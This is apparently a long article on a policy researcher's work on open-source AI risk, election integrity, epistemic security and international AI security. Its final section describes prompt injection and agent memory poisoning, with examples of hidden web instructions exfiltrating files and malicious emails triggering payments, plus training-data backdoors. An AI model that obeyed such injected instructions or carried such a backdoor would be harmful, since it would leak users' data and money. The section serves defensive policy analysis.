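Staged release gives the developer evidence before it makes the irreversible decision to release a model's weights. The developer first offers a small version through an API and watches how people use it, then repeats the process with larger versions. If it has to add many safeguards along the way, open release would probably lead to misuse, because users could remove those safeguards. If few problems appear, it can release the weights with more confidence. However, competitors may win customers during the delay.

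The authors suggest distributing control over AI through citizens' assemblies, boards with members chosen by the public, and regulation by democratic governments. In one of their more unusual proposals, a trust whose governing committee represents the public would hold a "golden share" that can outvote all of a company's other shares.

These alternatives also have weaknesses. Companies may give access to researchers they expect to be friendly, and even an independent researcher can study only what the company permits. Seger and her co-authors therefore propose that a body representing several interests should decide who gets access. Seger thought such methods could provide the "vast majority" of open-sourcing's benefits for safety research, but admitted that they would take much more money and organisation. Unlike publishing weights, which a developer can do in an afternoon, running a fair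 access system requires staff and rules for as long as the model matters.

The report's five recommendations follow from this analysis. Developers and governments should accept that some models will be too risky to open-source at first. Developers should assess the risks before a release, including what others could do by modifying the model, and consider safer ways to reach the same goals. Standards bodies, developers and open-source communities should agree on which components to share in which circumstances. Governments should enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, perhaps through liability law or licensing.

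### The marginal-risk criticism

Critics of restrictions argued that studies of open models often listed harms without showing how much the models added to them. For example, a language model may give a criminal the same instructions as a library book. In their view, releases should be judged by their marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing tools and information already make possible. Suppose two groups would succeed in an attack with existing tools, and three would succeed if an open model were also available. The model's marginal contribution would be one attack, so blaming its release for all three would be misleading.

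Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues developed this criticism in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They want anyone who warns of a misuse to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and give evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add, and of how hard it would be to defend against. They applied this test to earlier studies of misuse, including the GovAI report's discussion of cyberattacks, and found that the research was insufficient to establish whether the marginal risk was high or low.

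The GovAI report predates this paper but contains part of an answer. One factor it takes from Shevlane and Dafoe is whether an attacker would probably have acquired the relevant knowledge anyway, which concerns marginal risk. It also cites Anthropic's testing of its model Claude with biosecurity experts. Anthropic compared the help a model could give with what a person could do using the internet alone, and judged the effect "likely small today" but possibly serious within two or three years.

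Seger told Filan that she takes a similar approach, first assuming that AI will have no effect on a possible harm and then looking for ways that assumption could be wrong. The report does not do this consistently. Its survey of misuse covers scams, surveillance, propaganda and weapons, and for most of these it shows that AI could help but does not estimate how much open release would add.

The criticism applies most strongly to restricting the models of 2023, for which researchers could have gathered such evidence. It counts less against the report's conditional claim, because nobody can measure the marginal risk of a model that does not yet exist. The two sides still disagree about what to do when the evidence is poor. Seger and her co-authors want the developer to investigate before releasing a model, because a release cannot be reversed. Their critics emphasise that restrictions also have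 drawbacks, and that a long list of conceivable harms could justify restricting almost any useful technology.

Open models have since become far more capable, so researchers can now test on real systems some of what Seger and her co-authors could only anticipate. One precaution in the GovAI report is to keep a dangerous ability out of a model if users could easily remove a safeguard against it. Stability AI had already tried this with later versions of Stable Diffusion by removing inappropriate content from the training data. The method is probably harder to apply to hacking, because much of that skill comes from general programming ability.

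### Influence on policy in 2023

The report appeared about a month before the UK summit and President Biden's executive order on AI. According to Seger's profile at Tech Policy Press, her work helped set the stage for debate around both and informed an OECD working group. GovAI states that the open-sourcing report became the basis for a forthcoming OECD report on regulating open-source AI and was referenced in the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

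These claims come from a contributor's profile and her former employer, and both sources have reason to present the work favourably. The timing makes some influence plausible, since the executive order required the US Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. But Llama 2 had already made open release a prominent issue that summer, so officials would probably have had to address it even without the GovAI report.

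Seger wrote GovAI's response to a White House request for information on national priorities for AI with Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim. GovAI's profile of her also lists *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, a commentary on what should follow the first summit, held in Britain. On 23 February 2024, the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, published her article on the four meanings of AI democratisation and listed her new post as director of the digital policy research hub at Demos.

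## Digital policy at Demos and the move to the Tony Blair Institute, 2024 to 2026

Seger joined the think tank Demos in February 2024, according to The Org, a website that publishes organisation charts. She took charge of CASM, the think tank's digital policy research hub, whose initials originally stood for the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media. Demos, founded in 1993, also works on public services and the economy.

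CASM was known for analysing data. The DISARM Framework's entry on the CASM Digital Research Lab describes a joint venture between Demos and the University of Sussex that used machine learning to interpret large amounts of text. Its research included studies of Russian influence operations on Twitter and of social media during elections in Britain and Nigeria. Demos has since renamed the hub Demos Digital, and Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Demos* lists trustworthy technology and AI governance as the hub's main concerns.

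At GovAI, Seger had written for AI developers and for governments in general. Her team at Demos wrote mostly for British politicians, often with a particular law or election in mind, so its recommendations had to be ones a minister or party could carry out. Demos also tends to publish as an organisation, which makes her own contribution harder to identify than in her academic papers.

Sources disagree about her title. The Carnegie Council called her the director of CASM in early 2024, and most later profiles say Director of Digital Policy. Her Tech Policy Press profile lists her as Associate Director (Digital Policy and AI) and co-leader of Demos Digital. That title appears beside an article of 12 February 2026, but UCL Political Science Events' *Democracy In The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives her title as Director of Digital Policy for a seminar two weeks later. Both titles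 seem to have been in use at the same time.

### AI in the 2024 general election

Seger joined Demos in an election year. In April 2024, Demos published an open letter asking political parties to adopt a code of practice on generative AI. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2024), a Cambridge research centre that signed the letter, explains that the code had four commitments. Two of them were to label any significant use of generative AI clearly and never to use it to make materially misleading content, meaning content that may lead citizens to believe something is real when it is not.

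Hughes (2024), in *Four steps to protect our elections from AI interference*, describes what seems to be the same letter and names the consumer champion Martin Lewis and Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, among the signatories. The Minderoo Centre repeated the appeal to the major parties on 23 May, the day after the prime minister called the election, so evidently not all of the parties had signed up.

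A voluntary code suits political parties fairly well, because they have reputations to lose and opponents eager to report a breach. It does nothing about anonymous accounts or foreign governments. It also does not cover older methods of deception that don't use AI, such as cutting a genuine interview to reverse its meaning, which would mislead voters just as badly.

As the campaign began, Demos published a paper on short-term and longer-term remedies. Its introduction, reproduced in the Living Library's *Generative AI and Democracy*, cites polling by Demos and the fact-checking charity Full Fact showing that more than 60 per cent of the public were concerned about AI-generated content and deepfakes. That concern is a reason for politicians to respond, but it is weak evidence of how many votes such content changes.

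Seger discussed the same subjects in interviews. In March 2024 she talked to Wendell Wallach of the Carnegie Council about how to make generative AI safe and democratic. She also spoke to Undheim on the Futurized podcast while she was working on open-source policy and elections.

### Openness as a national strategy

In 2025 Demos returned to open-source AI with a report called *The Open Dividend*. Mozilla's *Open by Design* (2025) summarises the report's argument that Britain cannot outspend the United States or China on AI, but can collaborate more effectively by making models, datasets, computing power and safety tools easier to obtain. Demos expected this to lower the cost of adopting AI, make its development more transparent and reduce dependence on foreign companies. Mozilla is not a neutral reviewer, because it supported the report and has long promoted open-source software. Its summary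 credits Demos but does not name the authors.

The report sounds more enthusiastic about openness than Seger's 2023 paper on open-sourcing, but the two are compatible. The earlier paper concerned a small number of very powerful models that might be too dangerous to release, and much of what Demos wanted to open up falls outside that group. Someone who opposed releasing the most dangerous models could still support, for instance, a hospital adapting a small open model to summarise patients' letters on its own computers.

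The two positions are still in some tension in practice. Once hospitals and businesses have built services on open models, a government has an economic reason to oppose restrictions on releasing the next generation, even if safety tests give it cause for concern. A country that relies on foreign models also needs their developers to keep publishing them.

### The UK's information supply chains

A Demos discussion paper applied Seger's earlier subject, epistemic security, to Britain. It concerns information supply chains, meaning the people, institutions and technologies that carry information from its source to the public. A flood warning, for example, might pass from a government hydrologist to a local reporter, then through a social media platform to a resident. If the local paper has closed, or the platform shows the warning a day late, the resident may stay at home even though the forecast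 was good.

The publication date of Demos' *Epistemic security 2029* (2025) is uncertain. APO, an online library of policy research, posted it on 27 February 2025, but a question in Parliament dates it to 29 November 2024 and gives a different subtitle, so there may have been two versions. APO lists the paper among the work of Hannah Perry, Seger's colleague at Demos, but does not name Seger as an author, and Seger's part in writing it is unclear. The year in the title is the latest in which Britain can hold its next general election.

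The paper finds four vulnerabilities: the mass digitisation of communication, weakened news organisations, a greater risk of foreign influence, and gaps in regulation. The 2020 report had concentrated on how people find and judge information, including their loyalty to like-minded groups and the competition for their attention. Demos put more weight on institutions, which governments can change more directly than they can change how people think.

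The first of its five recommendations is a new analysis of the threats Britain faces now and may face later. Demos also asks the government to make clear who is responsible for epistemic security, since no single department obviously is. It wants new and updated regulation, and media policy that ministers use to help democratically important information reach the public. The last recommendation, on elections, is to create a way to call out suspected foreign influence, better protect candidates against online threats and intimidation, and limit political advertising.

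Calling out foreign influence is probably the most delicate of these measures. Suppose officials announce, four days before a vote, that a hostile state is promoting one candidate. The announcement would tell voters something important if it were true, but a false one could itself affect the result, and there may be no time to correct it. Much would depend on who made the announcement and how much evidence they had to publish.

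Parallel Parliament's *Defending Democracy Taskforce* (2025) records a question to the Home Office in May 2025 about whether the taskforce, which brings departments and agencies together to protect British democracy, had assessed the paper's implications for its policies. The minister Dan Jarvis replied on 5 June that officials had been in touch with Demos to learn more and consider any policy implications. He cited the Online Safety Act as one of the government's existing tools. He did not say that the taskforce had assessed the paper or promise any change in policy.

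### The Epistemic Security Network

Demos launched the Epistemic Security Network in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Hannah Perry* describes it as a policy platform and a home for collective efforts to strengthen information supply chains, and says that Perry led the launch. The Tony Blair Institute says that Seger co-founded a network at Demos to coordinate civil society's responses to AI-related information threats. It does not name the network, but the description fits. Both accounts can be true, since Perry could have led the launch of a network she and Seger founded together.

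Coordination helps here because the organisations see different parts of the problem. Fact-checkers may notice a false claim early without knowing who is behind it, while researchers who study coordinated accounts may recognise the campaign but be unable to reach the people it has misled.

### Four imagined crises

*Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, the largest epistemic security project of Seger's time at Demos, carries the network's name. Demos published it on 19 January 2026 in partnership with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Distillations/constellations lists Seger, Sam Stockwell, Tyrees Calnan, Henry Ajder, Jamie Hancock and Hannah Perry as the report's authors. Hancock was a digital policy researcher at Demos who had written about foreign interference and the effects of AI on election rights.

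In September 2025 Demos and CETaS brought together 30 experts from industry, universities and government. As in the 2020 project, the participants invented crises, mapped who could influence whom, and looked for places to intervene. They developed four scenarios, which Seger described in an article in February 2026. In one, a far-right group carries out a chemical attack, and a minority community blamed in deepfakes suffers violent reprisals. In another, corrupted digital records and unverifiable evidence bring the legal system to a standstill. In a third, a foreign technology power uses its control over digital infrastructure to cripple essential services in Britain.

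The remaining scenario is a financial crash. Hostile states spend months spreading exaggerated but plausible stories about British banks. Investigators then discover small thefts from customers' accounts, which propagandists present as proof of a cover-up, and official reassurances stop working. Fabricated videos of trusted financial figures spread through social media and messaging apps. Customers rush to move their money, banking systems cannot handle the load, and people who cannot open their banking app assume their savings have gone. When one bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, the public concludes that the collapse has begun.

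A rumour that a bank is failing is unusually dangerous because it can cause the bank to fail. A sound bank with £100 million in deposits might keep £20 million available and lend the rest as mortgages. If customers withdraw £25 million in an afternoon, the bank needs outside help, even though it has lost nothing on its loans. Even a customer who knows the rumour is false has a reason to withdraw her money if she expects other people to believe it. A correction must therefore persuade people that the bank is safe and that everyone else believes it is.

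Seger supports each step with a precedent. In 2019 a false rumour about Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp and prompted withdrawals, helped by a real fall in the bank's share price. Fraudsters have used fabricated videos of Martin Lewis to sell fake investments, and one victim lost £76,000. She adds that only 43 per cent of Britons think the government is trustworthy, which would make official reassurance less effective.

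These precedents make each step believable, although Metro Bank stayed solvent. The whole sequence is less likely than any one step. Five independent events, each with an even chance of happening, would all occur only about 3 per cent of the time. The probability in this scenario could be much higher, because an attacker would try to make the events coincide and each event makes the next more likely. Seger says the crash has not happened because the right combination of factors has not yet come together. That is reasonable, but the same could be said of many disasters that never occur.

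### What to strengthen

The participants concluded that no single measure would be enough. Seven areas for intervention came up in all four scenarios: local and regional news, media literacy, the provenance of content and data, cybersecurity, AI risk management, crisis protocols for online platforms, and government preparedness.

Several of them would help at different points in the bank run. Better cybersecurity might prevent the small thefts that made the rumour credible. Digital signatures could let viewers check whether a video of the chancellor came from the Treasury. A local reporter could confirm that the branch on the high street was open and paying out cash. With a protocol agreed in advance, platforms would know whom to contact when false stories began to spread, which could save several hours.

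The bank run scenario shows a limit of provenance tools. A signature can establish who published a video, but much of the damaging material in the scenario is true, including the reports of thefts and app failures. People need someone they trust to explain those facts, which is harder to arrange than a technical standard. Seger draws a similar lesson from the 2024 riots after the Southport attack, when official reporting was slow and speculation spread in its place.

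Some remedies for the bank run also lie outside the information system. Deposit insurance gives customers a reason to leave their money where it is whatever they read, and a central bank can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash. Neither would help someone who could not buy food that evening because her app had failed, so there is still a case for robust digital infrastructure. But a government working only from the seven areas could overlook some of the most effective ways to stop this crisis.

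According to the report's abstract, the seven areas promise to be the most efficient targets. To show this, the researchers would need to estimate each measure's cost and how much harm it prevents, which mapping scenarios does not do. Agreement across four scenarios is better evidence than agreement within one, but it is weaker than it looks because the same project produced all four, and all four involve the failure or abuse of digital systems.

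The new report is more practical than the 2020 one. Four of the seven recommendations in 2020 were about building the capacity to understand the problem, through monitoring, mapping, expert contacts and research. The new report lists systems to repair, several of which already have a responsible department or regulator. It also covers infrastructure failures. The main danger in the 2020 report was that people would believe the wrong things in an emergency, while the participants in 2025 also considered what happens when people cannot reach their bank or prove what is in a court record.

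The seven headings omit penalties for spreading falsehoods, which came first in 2020. The list is therefore less open to the objection that epistemic security lets officials punish dissent. That objection could still apply to platform protocols if they require companies to remove posts, rather than only to share information and make official updates easier to find.

The government does not seem to have published a formal reply to the report. The best guide to what happened next is *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to Tackle Bots* (Perry, 2026), written in July as Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer. Perry, by then interim director of Demos Digital, credited Starmer's government with investing in local news and planning to make trustworthy information more prominent online, but she thought these steps were too small. Crisis protocols were still voluntary for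 platforms, and she wanted Ofcom, the communications regulator, to enforce them. She also wanted the government to include information crises in its civil contingency planning. Riots in Southampton the month before, after a murder, had given her argument some urgency.

### The Tony Blair Institute

Seger had left Demos by the time Perry wrote. She was still there in February 2026, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence on the risks of advanced AI, listed her under Demos as a member of its writing group. By June, London Tech Week listed her as a Senior Policy Advisor at the Tony Blair Institute, an organisation founded by the former prime minister that advises governments around the world. No public profile gives her starting date, but judging by the UCL seminar, it was after 26 February. Her GovAI page still gives her old job.

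At the institute, she works on democratic resilience, cybersecurity and open-source policy, and leads its work on global AI governance. She remains affiliated with GovAI and with AI: Futures and Responsibility, a Cambridge research project, according to her OECD profile.

Her new employer's views on open source were already close to those of Demos. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) appeared on 9 February, while she was still at Demos, and cites *The Open Dividend*. It uses "middle powers" to mean countries with strong technology sectors that cannot compete with the United States and China at the frontier. It advises them not to build their own large language models from scratch, because such models soon fall behind, and to put the money instead into adapting existing models and into the tools, datasets and standards around them. The paper warns that openness does not remove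 a country's dependence on foreign chips and cloud services.

### Collective AI security

Seger turned from national strategy to international cooperation in *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, which she wrote with Hector de Rivoire, Nicolas Butts and Constance de Leusse. OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy site, published it on 21 May 2026. The four writers argue that no country can secure AI systems alone, because the systems and the attacks on them cross borders, and that governments should pool their research in three areas.

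One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. For example, an employee might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to reveal confidential files. Attackers can increasingly automate these attacks and reuse them, sometimes against different models. Seger and her co-authors want evaluators to test systems against attacks that adapt, because a filter that blocks known wording may miss new variations.

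The danger grows when the system can act. An AI agent with access to email and payments might send money to a criminal after reading a malicious message. If the attacker can plant an instruction in its long-term memory, the agent may keep misbehaving in later conversations. The paper notes that Banco Santander and Mastercard announced a live payment by an AI agent in March 2026, so the risk to customers' money is no longer remote. It recommends narrower permissions, better safeguards for memory, and research into fixed controls on what an agent can do. For example, a bank could block any payment to an account the customer had not approved, whatever the agent had concluded from its emails.

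Their remaining concern is model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data to change how a model behaves. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that as few as 250 malicious documents could give models of very different sizes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. The article also cites work at Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers mounted effective attacks by manipulating 0.1 per cent of the training data.

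In a collection of 100 million documents, 0.1 per cent is 100,000, and the number rises as the collection grows. If 250 documents are enough at any size, larger models offer no such protection, and an attacker could publish the necessary pages quite cheaply.

Poisoning also changes the argument about open models. The main worry in Seger's 2023 paper was that someone would download a model and misuse it. A poisoned model may instead harm the person who downloads it, because a backdoor can pass from the original into every version that other developers build on it. Microsoft researchers have begun developing ways to detect poisoned models, but the authors say these are not yet reliable across all models.

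They propose that the G7 and the OECD start with common benchmarks and testing environments, safer ways to share information about vulnerabilities, agreed reference points for secure design, and regular discussion between governments and companies. These modest measures would not require a treaty or shared legislation. The measures fit the problem well because a country that discovers a widely reusable attack can help every other country prepare for it.

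Sharing the discovery is also risky. Warnings are most useful when an attack works on many models, but such an attack would also do the most damage if it leaked, especially before anyone knew how to stop it. The paper recognises that such information must be handled securely but does not settle who should receive it. Membership is another difficulty, because China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and the Tony Blair Institute's February paper estimated that Chinese models accounted for 50 to 60 per cent of recent adoption of new open models. Shared tests could help a British hospital or bank examine one of those models before using it, but they would give the G7 little influence over how its developers train it.
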